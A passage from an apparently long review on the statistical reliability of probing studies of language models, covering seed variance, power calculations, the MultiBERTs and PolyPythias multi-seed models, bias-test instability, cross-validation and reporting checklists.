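This affects their conclusion that, in all seven models, the probe did at least as well as a second method, which applies the model's own output layer to its intermediate representations. For Gemma-4 E4B Base, the two methods tied at 0.604 with the seed used in the main results. The probe's mean over three seeds was 0.569, which puts it below the second method, but the difference amounts to fewer than two sentences and is too small to establish either ranking.

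The result for Qwen3-14B Instruct is much stronger. The probe got 47 or 48 sentences right with every seed, while the model itself answered about 38 correctly on average. Lu and colleagues then made the test harder by holding out every sentence with a given main verb. For sentences like the one with "promised", this increased the standard deviation between seeds for all five combinations of features they tried, by as much as 8 points (from 5 to 13). Each of these scores is based on only 24 sentences, but the pattern matches the larger spread that Stacey and colleagues found on unfamiliar data.

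### How much data does a comparison need?

Zhu and colleagues studied how large a dataset must be to distinguish two probing setups. They measured statistical power, the probability that a test detects a real difference, and aimed for at least 80%. For each dataset size, they trained probes with five seeds, repeatedly sampled the test sentences and counted how often McNemar's test found a significant difference. The training sets were four times as large as the test sets.

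| Comparison | Task | Test sentences |
|---|---|---|
| BERT and a copy damaged by training on scrambled text | Detect swapped words | 256 were enough |
| BERT and GloVe, an older set of fixed word vectors | Past or present tense | 1,024 were too few, 4,096 were enough |
| Logistic regression and a small neural network, both on BERT | Sentence length | 3,072 were enough |
| Logistic regression and a small neural network, both on BERT | Detect swapped words | 16,384 were too few |

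In the last comparison, the average gap between the two probes was only about one percentage point. Zhu and colleagues treat them as practically indistinguishable there and advise against collecting more data. A small difference could remain undetected, so their result doesn't show that the probes are equally good.

Their power estimate has a weakness when the better setup depends on the seed. As they describe it, the estimate counts every significant difference, whichever setup does better. If layer 1 did significantly better with one seed and layer 2 with another, as could have happened with ELMo, both results would raise the estimated power.

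They also offer a formula for planning a dataset from a small pilot study. It uses a theoretical limit on how far a trained probe's accuracy can be from the best possible accuracy, and requires that limit to be at most half the gap *g* between the two setups. The number of training examples is

*n* = 8 ln(2|F|/δ) / *g*²,

where |F| is the number of possible probes and δ is the accepted probability of error, which they set to 10⁻⁸. Halving the gap quadruples the recommended number.

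The recommendation is therefore very sensitive to a few bad runs. For BERT and GloVe, the average gap was 3.6 points in the pilot with 1,024 test sentences but only 0.9 points in the pilot with 4,096. The smaller gap raised the recommendation from about 304,000 training sentences to 4.6 million, although 16,384 were enough in the power test. Zhu and colleagues attribute the jump to several poorly trained probes.

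The formula also uses the wrong number of possible probes. A probe with *D* + 1 weights of 32 bits each can take 2 to the power of 32(*D* + 1) forms, but the paper uses 2³² × (*D* + 1). For BERT's 768 features, the correct number would make the recommendations more than 350 times as large. The power tests are a better guide because they don't depend on this formula.

A simpler calculation gives the approximate number of test examples for 80% power in McNemar's test at the 5% level:

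*n* ≈ 7.85 × *d*/*g*²,

where *d* is the share of examples that exactly one of the two probes gets right. If *d* is 2%, detecting a gap of 0.2 points takes about 39,000 words, so the Penn Treebank's 56,684 test words would be enough. Several tasks in oLMpics, a collection of reasoning tests for language models, have about 500 test questions. With that many questions and a *d* of 20%, the gap would have to be about 5.6 points. With 48 sentences and a *d* of 30%, it would have to be about 22 points.

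This calculation treats both probes as fixed. Adding test examples gives a more precise estimate of the gap between these two probes, but it doesn't reduce the variation between probe seeds. A comparison of layers therefore also needs an average over several seeds. Even a precise average describes only the one pretrained model whose representations the probes used.

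## Would a probing result survive pretraining the language model again?

In models of up to 410 million parameters, broad probing results, such as how much linguistic information a model holds and when in training that information appears, mostly survive a new pretraining seed. Answers to individual questions, some measurements of social bias and small differences between scores often don't. There is little evidence about larger models, because developers almost always pretrain them only once.

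### One model, or the procedure that produced it?

The statement "layer 1 of ELMo is better than layer 2 for predicting parts of speech" can describe either the ELMo model that anyone can download or the models that ELMo's training procedure generally produces. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, call the single trained model an "artifact". The procedure includes the architecture, the training data, the method of choosing starting weights and the training objective.

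A claim about one model is sometimes enough. For example, a company that uses a probe to detect requests for help with cyberattacks only needs the probe to work on the model it has deployed. But someone who asks whether pretraining on text teaches grammar is asking about the pretraining procedure, and a single released model is only one sample of what that procedure can produce.

Repeating the probe doesn't enlarge that sample. Suppose the true average probe score varies between pretrained models with standard deviation *a*, and single probes on the same model vary around that average with standard deviation *b*. A study that trains *k* probes on each of *m* pretrained models then estimates the procedure's average score with a variance of

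(*a*² + *b*²/*k*) / *m*.

Training probes with more seeds on one pretrained model reduces *b*²/*k* but leaves *a*² unchanged. Estimating *a* requires at least two pretrained models.

Voita and Titov trained all their probes on representations from the same ELMo model, so they showed that description length is stable over five probe seeds only for that model. Similarly, Lu and colleagues' near-perfect probe scores on Qwen3-14B Instruct are strong evidence about the released model, but they don't show how much the result would change if the developers pretrained Qwen3-14B again.

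### Twenty-five pretrainings of BERT

Sellam and colleagues pretrained BERT-base 25 times, with new initial weights and a new data order each time, to make claims about BERT's procedure testable. Each run took about 4.5 days on 16 of Google's Cloud TPU v2 chips. They released all 25 models, called the MultiBERTs, so other researchers can repeat an experiment on each one without doing the pretraining themselves.

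The original BERT, the model behind thousands of published results, scored within the range of the 25 new models on most tasks. But it beat all of them at recognizing duplicate questions and did worse than they did on SQuAD, so it is not a typical member of the group. On SQuAD 2.0, the new models scored 1.9 to 2.9 points higher on average (95% interval). They were trained for two million steps instead of one million, so the gap may not come from the seed.

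### How does the Multi-Bootstrap work?

The same paper introduced the Multi-Bootstrap, which estimates the uncertainty from pretraining seeds and test examples together. It starts from a table of predictions with one row per test example and one column per pretrained model.

1. Draw as many models as there are columns, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
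2. Draw as many test examples as there are rows in the same way, and use these examples for every model drawn.
3. Score each drawn model on the drawn examples, and average over the models. If a model has several probes, average over all of them.
4. Repeat this many times (Sellam and colleagues used 1,000). The spread of the averages shows how uncertain the original average is.

Comparing two methods means taking the difference between their averages in each repetition. The p-value for the claim that the new method is better is the share of repetitions in which it does worse.

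The comparison is paired if both methods start from the same pretrained models, for example if a researcher measures each of the 25 models before and after changing it. A comparison of two layers of the same model is also paired. In a paired comparison, each repetition uses the same drawn models and examples for both methods. If the methods required separate pretraining runs, the comparison is unpaired, and each repetition draws models separately for each method but uses the same examples for both.

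Pairing can help a lot because both members of a pair share an entire pretrained network. Sellam and colleagues compared BERT after one million and two million steps, using five pretraining seeds. The estimated MNLI accuracies overlapped considerably, but the difference of 0.7 points was almost always positive (p < 0.001).

However, the method is less reliable with so few models. With *m* models, the bootstrap estimate of the standard error from pretraining is on average √((*m* − 1)/*m*) times the true value, which makes it too low by roughly 2% for 25 models, 11% for five and 29% for two. With a single model, every draw contains the same column, so the estimated effect of pretraining is zero. A researcher who ran the method on one released model would get a narrow interval that left out pretraining, the main source of uncertainty.

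### A bias score that depends on the pretraining seed

Sellam and colleagues used the 25 models to study gender bias in matching pronouns to the people they refer to. They trained a small two-layer classifier, effectively a probe, on the representations of each frozen BERT. They tested it on Winogender, a set of 720 sentences about 60 occupations. The bias score is the correlation between the classifier's gender preference for each occupation and that occupation's actual gender balance in the United States, so a score of 0 means no such bias.

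Five classifiers were trained for each pretrained model. Accuracy was similar across all of them, at 62.6% with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, but the bias score ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7.

Some of that range comes from training the classifiers. To separate this from the effect of pretraining, Sellam and colleagues first averaged the five scores for each pretrained model. These averages had a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.11. They then averaged random sets of five classifiers drawn from the whole collection, regardless of model. If pretraining didn't matter, these averages would vary about as much as the first ones, but their standard deviation was only 0.05. These rounded figures imply that the pretraining seed accounts for at least two-thirds of the variance between single classifiers, and possibly nearly all of it.

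As a further check, they trained 25 new classifiers on each of five pretrained models. The average bias score was 0.368 for pretraining seed 0 and 0.571 for seed 1, a difference of 0.203 (p = 0.009). Training a thousand classifiers on the seed 0 model alone would give a precise estimate of about 0.37, but would not show that another pretraining run gives 0.57.

The p-value is too low, because Sellam and colleagues chose seed 1 after seeing that it differed from the others. Five models form ten pairs, so a Bonferroni correction raises the p-value to 0.09. The comparison of 0.11 with 0.05 is better evidence because it uses all 25 models.

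They also tried to reduce the bias by swapping the gendered pronouns in some of the training text. Another 50,000 steps of pretraining on this text lowered the bias score by 0.162 on average (paired, p = 0.001). They then pretrained 25 new models on such text from the start, and the average score was about 0.065 lower than with the shorter treatment. Whether that extra improvement looks real depends on what the bootstrap resamples.

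| Resampled | p-value |
|---|---|
| Pretraining seeds only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

Resampling only the seeds makes the improvement look well established, but it assumes that these 60 occupations are the only ones of interest. Resampling both seeds and occupations leaves it unclear whether there is an improvement. More pretraining runs alone would not help much, because the choice of occupations is enough to make the result uncertain.

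### Bias tests that change sign

Some tests of internal representations use no trained probe, but their results can still change with the pretraining seed. Aribandi, Tay and Metzler (2021), in *How Reliable are Model Diagnostics?*, pretrained BERT-base and BERT-large five times each and applied the Sentence Encoder Association Tests, which compare the directions of sentence vectors. One test measures whether sentences about mental illness are closer than sentences about physical illness to sentences about temporary things. The sign of the result shows the direction of the association.

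On several tests, models pretrained with identical settings but different seeds gave results with opposite signs, and the results were statistically significant for only some seeds. Two teams could therefore pretrain the same model and report opposite biases. The result for a single model also changed when Aribandi and colleagues used the vectors of the key words instead of the whole sentence, so the seed is not the only source of instability.

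Ordinary scores did not reveal this. After fine-tuning, the five BERT-base models had a mean accuracy of 92.1% on QNLI, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points.

Aribandi and colleagues found that sentences for opposing concepts, such as pleasant and unpleasant, often did not form separate clusters. If a model barely separates two groups, the direction from one to the other is mostly noise. They also point out that pretraining rewards good predictions and doesn't constrain how the vectors are arranged. Trained probes may be less fragile because each one is fitted to its own model and can use whichever direction works there.

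A different kind of bias test checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a matching one without the stereotype. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports two such tests on ten pretraining runs of a 410-million-parameter model. The standard deviation of the overall score across runs was only 1.21 points on the first test, CrowS-Pairs, and 0.84 on the second. On CrowS-Pairs, the lowest and highest overall scores were 3.94 points apart, but for stereotypes about physical appearance the gap was 19.44 points.

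Yahia and colleagues conclude that an overall score can hide larger differences within individual types of bias. However, the physical appearance category has only 63 sentence pairs in the original version of the test. The scores of ten models that chose at random on 63 pairs would typically span about 19 points, so the range doesn't show that the seeds differ in real bias. Van der Wal and colleagues also suspect that the large variance of their gender-bias measures reflects unreliable tests.

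### Do the same layers hold the same information?

Claims about layers are harder to transfer between pretraining runs than claims about the whole model. Models from two runs can store the same information in different positions, so a probe trained on one generally won't work on the other.

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *All Roads Lead to Rome?*, compared the layers of the 25 MultiBERTs after correcting for this. For each pair of models, they trained an invertible neural network to translate one model's sentence vectors into the other's, then measured the remaining distance. This distance was about 0.02 for layers 1 to 6 and rose from 0.03 to over 0.06 in layers 7 to 12. Fine-tuning roughly doubled the maximum, to 0.12, but the lower layers stayed similar across models.

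This suggests that probing results for the lower layers of BERT are more likely to survive a new pretraining run. The evidence is indirect, because Ren and colleagues did not train probes. They also didn't adjust their distances for the typical size of the numbers in each layer, and differences in that size could explain some of the increase.

Their translation is also nonlinear. They replaced the final representations of one fine-tuned model with translated ones from another and measured accuracy on MNLI. Accuracy averaged 75.8% with the invertible network and 37.2% with a linear translation (guessing would give about 33%). Two models might therefore hold the same information in forms that a linear probe can't read equally well, so a lower probe score after a second pretraining run wouldn't prove that the information was missing.

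Relationships between layers of the same model may be more stable. *Logic Before Language* (2026) pretrained each model with three seeds and reports that the pattern of which layers resemble each other was very similar across seeds.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, separates claims about what a component does from claims about when it develops and where it sits. He tested this distinction on attention heads, which pass information between tokens (words or parts of words). Some heads draw mainly on the preceding token. In models with 14 to 410 million parameters, these heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps whatever the seed, but their positions varied considerably more than their timing. By analogy, "models trained this way encode parts of speech" is a safer claim than "layer 5 encodes them best".

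### Probing the PolyPythias models

The broadest evidence that probing results survive a new pretraining run comes from the PolyPythias models, which were pretrained with ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Van der Wal and colleagues probed them on seven tasks: parts of speech, grammatical dependencies, names, word meanings, references to the same person or thing, sentiment and topic. Their description-length probe learns its own weighted mixture of the layers.

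The probe's F1 and description length, measured relative to the same model before any training, began to improve after about 1,000 of the 143,000 pretraining steps. F1 rose quickly until about step 10,000, then stayed level for most tasks, except in the smallest models. These trajectories were largely consistent across seeds.

The paper also reports average correlations between model sizes of 0.99 for F1 and 0.98 for relative description length. These figures are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem, because they combine all tasks and checkpoints, and any two models that start with no linguistic knowledge and then acquire it will show a similar rise. Even with a correlation of 0.99, final scores can still differ by more than the small gaps many probing papers interpret. Because the probe mixes the layers, the experiment also doesn't test whether the best layer stays the same.

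The two outlier runs at 410 million parameters had sudden jumps in training loss and poor final accuracy. No run at the four smaller sizes was an outlier by the same rule. Ten runs are too few to estimate how often this happens, since the 95% interval is about 3% to 56%. The two runs' parameter statistics diverged from those of the other runs long before their scores fell. Even so, van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final performance reliably.

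As in fine-tuning, the direction of an effect can be more stable than its size. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studied a stage of training in which models do worse than chance on sentences that repeat a name. Across nine PolyPythias runs with 160 million parameters, each run's lowest accuracy ranged from 14.7% to 36.3%. Replacing the repeated name with a different one increased the models' preference for the right answer in all nine runs.

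### Why are averages stable when single answers aren't?

PolyPythias models of the same size had similar accuracy but often disagreed on individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for identical answers and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa between seeds settled at about 0.5, which means two models choose the same answer about 62% of the time on questions with four equally common answers.

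In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) found the same contrast in BERT. They pretrained BERT at five sizes, with ten seeds per size, and fine-tuned each model five times. On MNLI, two BERT-base models with different pretraining seeds gave different answers to 10.6% of the examples, but overall accuracy had a standard deviation of only about 0.2 points. Much of this disagreement comes from fine-tuning, since models that shared a pretraining seed still differed on 8.5%.

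As with McCoy and colleagues' fine-tuned models, most of these disagreements cancel out in the average. If two models disagree on a share *D* of *N* examples, and each answer varies independently of the others, the standard deviation of accuracy is at most

√(*D*/(2*N*)).

For 10.6% disagreement on the 9,815 MNLI examples, the formula gives 0.23 points, close to what Zhong and colleagues observed. The same disagreement on 48 examples would give 3.3 points. The formula also applies to a probe's predictions, so a researcher who examines which sentences a probe gets wrong is studying the part of the result most likely to change.

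The cancellation fails when one pretraining run affects many answers in the same direction, as can happen on unfamiliar data. Sellam and colleagues fine-tuned the MultiBERTs on MNLI and tested them on the HANS sentences where a shortcut gives the wrong answer. Models agreed on 88.3% of these when they shared a pretraining seed and on 81.9% when they did not. Accuracy varied by almost 20 points across pretraining seeds.

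The seed also affects a model's predictions more for some words than for others. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of five PolyPythias models trained with different seeds. By the end of training, the models agreed fairly well on common words and on function words such as "the". They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and their predictions for rare words differed more than before training. A probing result that depends on rare words may therefore be less likely to survive a new pretraining run than one about frequent grammatical words, although the study compared the models' output and did not test probes.

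### What is known about larger models?

Multi-seed results become scarce above 410 million parameters. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) lists ten Pythia seeds at each size up to 410 million but only one at each size from 1 to 12 billion. Van der Wal and colleagues mention another team that pretrained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 ten times, but that team did not release the models, so nobody else can probe them.

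It isn't clear whether larger models depend less on the seed. Fehlauer and colleagues found that the larger PolyPythias models became more alike across seeds late in training, while the smallest never did. If that trend continues, probing results should transfer better between large models trained from different seeds. But the only outlier runs in PolyPythias were at the largest size, and the remaining runs at that size also varied more in when they moved from one training phase to the next.

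*Physics of Language Models* (2025) pretrained 1.3-billion-parameter models with eight seeds, on 100 billion tokens each, and their accuracy on several benchmarks also varied greatly. Accuracy still varied substantially when the data order was fixed and only the initial weights changed. The models differed relatively little in how well they predicted ordinary text, so similar pretraining losses don't guarantee similar abilities.

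In "pre-pretraining," a model trains briefly on artificial sequences, such as nested brackets, before it trains on ordinary text. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) repeated identical setups three times, starting with models of 154 million parameters. For some languages, the procedure made training more efficient in one run and less efficient in another, so a single run could have supported either conclusion about it.

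Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, tested the method on models of up to 7 billion parameters. They repeated only one comparison, at 3 billion parameters, with three seeds. For the others, they call a gain stable if it exceeds its standard deviation across checkpoints of the same run, which doesn't measure variation between pretraining seeds. The breadth of the study partly makes up for this, since scores rose by at least 0.6 points in 9 of 12 combinations of model size and training data, each with its own pretraining run. This is better evidence for a general benefit than for the size of the gain in any one combination.

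Probing studies of large models rarely have even that much repetition. Aribandi and colleagues advise researchers in this position to limit their conclusions to the particular model they tested.

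## How should a probing study be designed and reported?

Researchers should decide which claim to test before they train any probes, because the claim determines which scores they need. To compare two layers, they need an average over many runs, often 16 or more per layer. To claim that a probe can extract something with enough effort, they need a curve showing how scores change with the tuning budget. More seeds make an average more precise, but they don't correct for a small test set or for a dataset on which probes can score well by memorizing.

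### Frozen or fine-tuned ELMo?

In 2019, Peters, Ruder and Smith found that ELMo worked better frozen than fine-tuned. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested whether that conclusion depends on the tuning budget. They trained a classifier to label film-review sentences as positive or negative from three kinds of input: GloVe word vectors alone, GloVe with frozen ELMo, and GloVe with fine-tuned ELMo. They tried 50 random hyperparameter settings for each input and converted the number of runs into hours. An average run took 27 minutes with GloVe alone and 1.9 hours with frozen ELMo.

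| Tuning time | Input with the highest expected accuracy | Frozen-ELMo runs that fit in this time |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 hours | GloVe alone | About 1 |
| 6 hours to 1 day | GloVe and frozen ELMo | 3 to 13 |
| 10 days | GloVe and fine-tuned ELMo | About 127 |

Frozen representations therefore do better than fine-tuning at medium budgets but worse at large ones. This comparison is the closest the 2019 paper comes to probing, although its classifier was much larger than a typical probe.

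GloVe's lead at small budgets is weak evidence of how much information the vectors hold, because in two hours a team can tune the GloVe classifier four times but can barely finish one run with frozen ELMo. The best frozen-ELMo run reached 91.4% on the validation data and the best GloVe run 87.6%, a difference of about 33 sentences.

The 10-day result is less certain than it looks, because fifty runs with frozen ELMo take only about four days and its curve had no data beyond that point. A longer search might have found better settings for the frozen version too.

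### Which summary fits which claim?

| Claim | What to report |
|---|---|
| A typical probe of this design reads the property from this layer | Mean or median over seeds, with the spread |
| A probe can read the property if someone tunes it well | Expected best score as a function of the number of runs, with the ranges searched |
| This particular probe is good enough to use | Score of the chosen probe on examples that played no part in choosing it |
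| Models pretrained this way encode the property | Scores from several pretrained models, with an interval from the Multi-Bootstrap |

The mean and the median can favor different methods. In *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) fine-tuned BERT and a multilingual model, XLM-RoBERTa, on small samples of Yelp reviews. XLM-RoBERTa scored higher in 70% to 85% of the comparisons that used a single split of the data, but BERT had a slightly higher mean because a few XLM-RoBERTa runs failed badly. XLM-RoBERTa is probably the better choice for someone who trains once, but someone who trains many models without checking them may prefer BERT. Reporting the mean, the median and the individual scores lets readers decide which method suits them.

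Few, if any, probing papers report an expected-performance curve. One reason may be that simple probes have little to tune. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026), for example, varies only the penalty strength of its linear probes and plots the score at each value. Because there is only one hyperparameter and the seed has no effect, that plot is more informative than a best-of-*n* curve. A best-of-*n* curve is more useful for probes with hidden layers, where learning rate, width, dropout and seed all vary.

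### A design for comparing two layers

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a probe predicts parts of speech better from layer A than from layer B of the same frozen model. A sound comparison could go as follows.

1. Before training, write down the two layers, the probe design, the measure and the smallest gap that would matter.
2. Divide the data by sentence, so that words from one sentence never appear in both the training and test sets. Use the same division for both layers.
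3. Tune the probe for each layer with the same number of random hyperparameter settings, and choose the best setting on the validation data.
4. Do the same for every baseline, such as a control task with random tags or an untrained copy of the model.
5. Keep the chosen settings and train new probes with seeds that played no part in the tuning. Use the same list of seeds for both layers.
6. Score these probes on the test data, and report the average difference with its uncertainty.

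The new seeds in the fifth step keep out any luck that helped the winning setting.

Baselines should get as many runs as the probe they are compared with, because the best score tends to rise with the number of runs. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1 point across runs. A researcher who reports the best of 20 probes on the real tags, but runs only one probe on the random tags, raises the apparent selectivity by about 1.9 points on average.

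The choice of baseline can matter more than the seeds. Stacey and colleagues compared their probes with the probability that the language model assigns to its own answer, which needs no training. On short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, this baseline scored 0.57. The middle-layer probe scored 0.63 on familiar data, but only 0.46 when trained on other datasets that included the same task, a score that might look like a success without the baseline.

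### How many seeds?

Let σ be the standard deviation of scores between seeds and δ the smallest gap worth detecting. With *n* independent runs per layer, the gap between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/*n*). To have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference at the 5% level, δ must be about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to reach the threshold, plus 0.84 so that 80% of results pass it. Solving for *n* gives

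*n* ≈ 15.7 × σ²/δ².

If σ and δ are both 0.02, or 2 points of accuracy, the researcher needs 16 runs per layer. A *t*-test needs 17, because it accounts for σ being an estimate. Detecting a gap half as large takes 63 runs per layer.

Using the same seeds and data for both layers can reduce this number. If the two layers' scores have a correlation of ρ across runs, the number of pairs is

15.7 × (1 − ρ) × σ²/δ².

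With ρ = 0.5, the example needs 8 pairs, or about 10 with a *t*-test. But sharing seeds doesn't guarantee a positive correlation. In the earlier comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.36. With that value, the example would need 22 pairs. Sharing the data split is more likely to help, since an easy set of test sentences should raise both layers' scores.

Researchers rarely know σ beforehand, and a small pilot study gives only a rough estimate. After five runs, the 95% interval for σ extends from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, so a study calculated to need 16 runs could need anywhere from 6 to 132. If σ is similar in every layer, pooling five runs on each of 12 layers narrows the interval to between 0.83 and 1.25 times the estimate.

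Searching for the best of 12 layers also takes more runs than comparing two layers chosen in advance. There are 66 possible pairs, and a Bonferroni correction for all of them raises the requirement in the example from 16 to 36 runs per layer.

### More seeds don't enlarge the test set

The formula gives the number of runs needed to compare the layers on one test set. A claim about new sentences must also account for the choice of test examples, which running more seeds doesn't change.

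Suppose σ is 2 points and, on 10% of the test questions, one of the two layers is always right and the other always wrong. The table gives the standard error of the gap in points.

| Runs per layer | Test questions | From seeds | From test questions | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 3.16 |
| 16 | 500 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1.58 |
| 100 | 500 | 0.28 | 1.41 | 1.44 |
| 32 | 3,850 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.71 |

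A true gap of 2 points is hard to detect with 500 questions, even with 100 runs per layer. With 3,850 questions and 32 runs, the researcher has an 80% chance of detecting it.

Eve and colleagues make the same distinction mathematically. One part of the test-set error is common to every model trained on the same split, and the other changes from run to run. Averaging over seeds reduces only the second part. For a method without randomness, such as penalized logistic regression, the second part is zero, so repeating the run doesn't reduce the error.

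### How much does cross-validation help?

Cross-validation reduces the shared error by changing which examples are in the test set. In the version that Eve and colleagues studied, the researcher repeatedly splits the dataset at random into training and test sets, trains a new model each time and averages the scores.

They measured the benefit as a "sample gain". A gain of 5 means cross-validation reduced the test-set noise as much as a single test set five times as large would. On real data, 20 splits gave gains of up to about 11. In simulations with 200 splits, the gain was about 5 for ridge regression (a linear method that penalizes large weights), 10 for a small neural network and 15 for a method that uses random features.

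These differences follow from an approximate formula for the gain from *K* splits:

gain ≈ *K* / (1 + (*K* − 1)ω).

Here ω, the redundancy, is the share of the data in each test set multiplied by the correlation between two models' errors on examples both were tested on. If each test set holds 20% of the data and all models make the same errors, ω is 0.2 and the gain cannot exceed 5. Ridge regression came close to that limit, with a gain of 4.8. Models that make different errors after each split gain more.

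Eve and colleagues tested image classifiers and fine-tuned language models but did not test probes. Linear probes with a penalty are similar to ridge regression, so they will probably gain about as much from repeated splitting as ridge regression does. Probes with hidden layers may gain more. A researcher can estimate ω after three to five splits and stop if more splits would add little.

The splits overlap, so their scores are not independent, and the seed formula above doesn't apply to them. Dividing the standard deviation by √*K* makes the result look too precise. Eve and colleagues cite an approximation by Nadeau and Bengio (2003) for the overlap, which implies a standard error of about

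*S* × √(1/*K* + test size/training size),

where *S* is the standard deviation across splits. With 20 splits and 20% of the data in each test set, this is 0.55*S*, while the usual formula gives 0.22*S*. The approximation may be too cautious for methods whose errors vary a lot between splits.

Cross-validation doesn't settle close comparisons either. BERT had the higher mean on the Yelp reviews, but a single split showed this in only 24% of repetitions, and twenty splits showed it in only 56%.

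### What can't repetition repair?

If every run has the same flaw, averaging over runs gives a precise but wrong answer. Many probing datasets have such a flaw, because the same words appear in the training and test data. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, examined 17 datasets and estimated the share of test examples a probe could get right by memorizing its training examples. The share was 97% for parts of speech in the Penn Treebank and 87% for a set of names in news text, but only 3% for a set of relations between nouns.

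The 97% is probably too high, though the overlap is still large enough to matter. Ray Choudhury and Kalra say they counted a test example only if it had a single label in the training data, but many common English words have several possible tags, so the figure may include every test word that also appeared in training.

They then removed the examples that a probe could memorize and compared BERT with an untrained copy that had random weights. When the task was to divide sentences into phrases, a linear probe lost 12% of its accuracy with BERT and 25% with the untrained copy. Probes lost more accuracy with the untrained copy on 11 of the 17 datasets, which suggests that memorization had hidden part of BERT's advantage.

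More seeds would not have exposed this. Ray Choudhury and Kalra trained each probe three times, and every score was within 0.1% of the average.

They conclude that researchers don't need description length to tell a pretrained model from an untrained one, since ordinary probes can do so on filtered data. That is reasonable for this comparison, but it doesn't show that accuracy can separate two layers of the same pretrained model, where the gaps are much smaller.

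The training procedure can also favor one side of a comparison in every run. In *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*, Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026) studied probes that predict whether an image classifier's answer is correct. They tested whether "routing" signals, which describe the path an input takes through the network, add information beyond the classifier's own confidence. As a control, they generated new labels from the confidence alone, so the routing signals could not add information.

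A small neural probe still seemed to benefit from the routing signals in 308 of 600 evaluations, while a linear probe never did. The software kept the version of each neural probe with the best validation accuracy, but Liang and colleagues compared the probes by log loss, which also depends on how confident each prediction is. The baseline, a confidence-only probe, reached its best accuracy at epoch 18 on average, but its best log loss at epoch 56. The software therefore kept an undertrained baseline, which made the routing signals look useful.

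Liang and colleagues then trained the probes for a fixed number of epochs and chose versions from the same runs, once by accuracy and once by log loss. Choosing by accuracy gave 50 false gains in 120 evaluations, and choosing by log loss gave none. However, when they added a weak real signal, the corrected comparison missed it in all 40 attempts, while a test based on reshuffling the routing signals found it in 21.

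Researchers can check for this kind of bias by running their whole procedure on a comparison with no real difference. In a study comparing two layers, they could compare layer A with itself, using different seeds for two sets of runs and treating one set as the baseline. If much more than 5% of such comparisons show significant differences, something in the procedure is wrong.

### Should researchers vary only the seed?

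Bethard considers it safe to vary the random seed to choose one good model, to combine models by voting, or to measure how sensitive a method is to the seed, but not to compare methods. Bethard's survey found risky uses in more than half of its papers, and it may understate the problem because it only covered papers that mention a "random seed". Many papers that don't mention one probably used a single fixed seed.

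By this standard, the design above is partly risky because its final runs differ only in their seeds. Bethard would vary every hyperparameter in those runs. This objection is partly valid for layers, because their representations can differ in scale, so a learning rate that suits one layer may not suit another. Tuning each layer separately solves most of this problem.

Varying everything also requires more runs. In Bajgar and colleagues' experiments, scores spread about 2.4 times as widely when the hyperparameters varied as when only the seed did, so an equally precise average would take about six times as many runs. That average would also include settings that no one would choose in practice.

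Whether to fix or vary the probe's settings depends on the claim. Fixed settings are enough to support the claim "this probe, tuned in this way, reads the property better from layer A". A researcher who claims that layer A is better for probes in general should vary the settings and the probe design as well. Bethard accepts a single seed when resources are extremely limited, if the paper acknowledges the risk.

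### What should the paper report?

In *Show Your Work*, Dodge and colleagues proposed a checklist and compared it with their sample of 50 papers from EMNLP 2018.

| Item | Share of papers that reported it |
|---|---|
| Training, validation and test splits | 92% |
| Best hyperparameters | 74% |
| Code | 30% |
| Validation accuracy | 24% |
| Computing hardware | 18% |
| Average running time | 14% |
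| Method of choosing hyperparameters | 14% |
| Distribution of scores | 10% |
| Number of hyperparameter settings tried | 10% |
| Ranges searched | 8% |

No paper reported every item on the checklist. The items reported least often are the ones readers need to interpret a best score. To describe the distribution of scores, the checklist recommends reporting expected validation performance or another measure of the mean and variance for each number of trials.

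A probing paper should also include some details that are not on this list:

- which sources of randomness the seed controlled, and whether the data split changed with it
- how many probes the researchers trained in total, including those for tuning and those they abandoned
- how much tuning each baseline received
- how many test examples also appear in the training data
- how many pretrained models the result comes from.

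For the two-layer example, the main result could read: "Layer A scored 2.0 points higher than layer B on average over 16 paired runs (95% interval 0.5 to 3.5). Each run used a new seed for initialization and data order, and all runs used the same test set and pretrained model." These details make clear that the interval covers random variation in probe training but not the choice of test sentences or the pretraining seed.

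### What do conferences require now?

Language processing conferences adopted a version of the 2019 checklist in 2020. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analyzed the answers for 10,405 papers submitted to four conferences in 2020 and 2021. On one item, two of the conferences mentioned expected validation performance by name, or the mean and variance for each number of trials, while the other two required only summary statistics, such as a mean or error bars. The share of authors who answered "yes" differed by 27.3 points between the EMNLP 2020 and 2021 wordings, so the answers depend heavily on the question. Across all four conferences, fewer than half the authors answered "yes".

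The current ACL Rolling Review checklist no longer mentions the curve. In the version reproduced in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026), the question about single runs, maximums and means also covers descriptive statistics, such as error bars. Another covers the hyperparameter search and the best values found, but does not specifically mention the number of trials or the ranges. Authors may answer "no" if they explain why, so a paper with one run per method can still comply.

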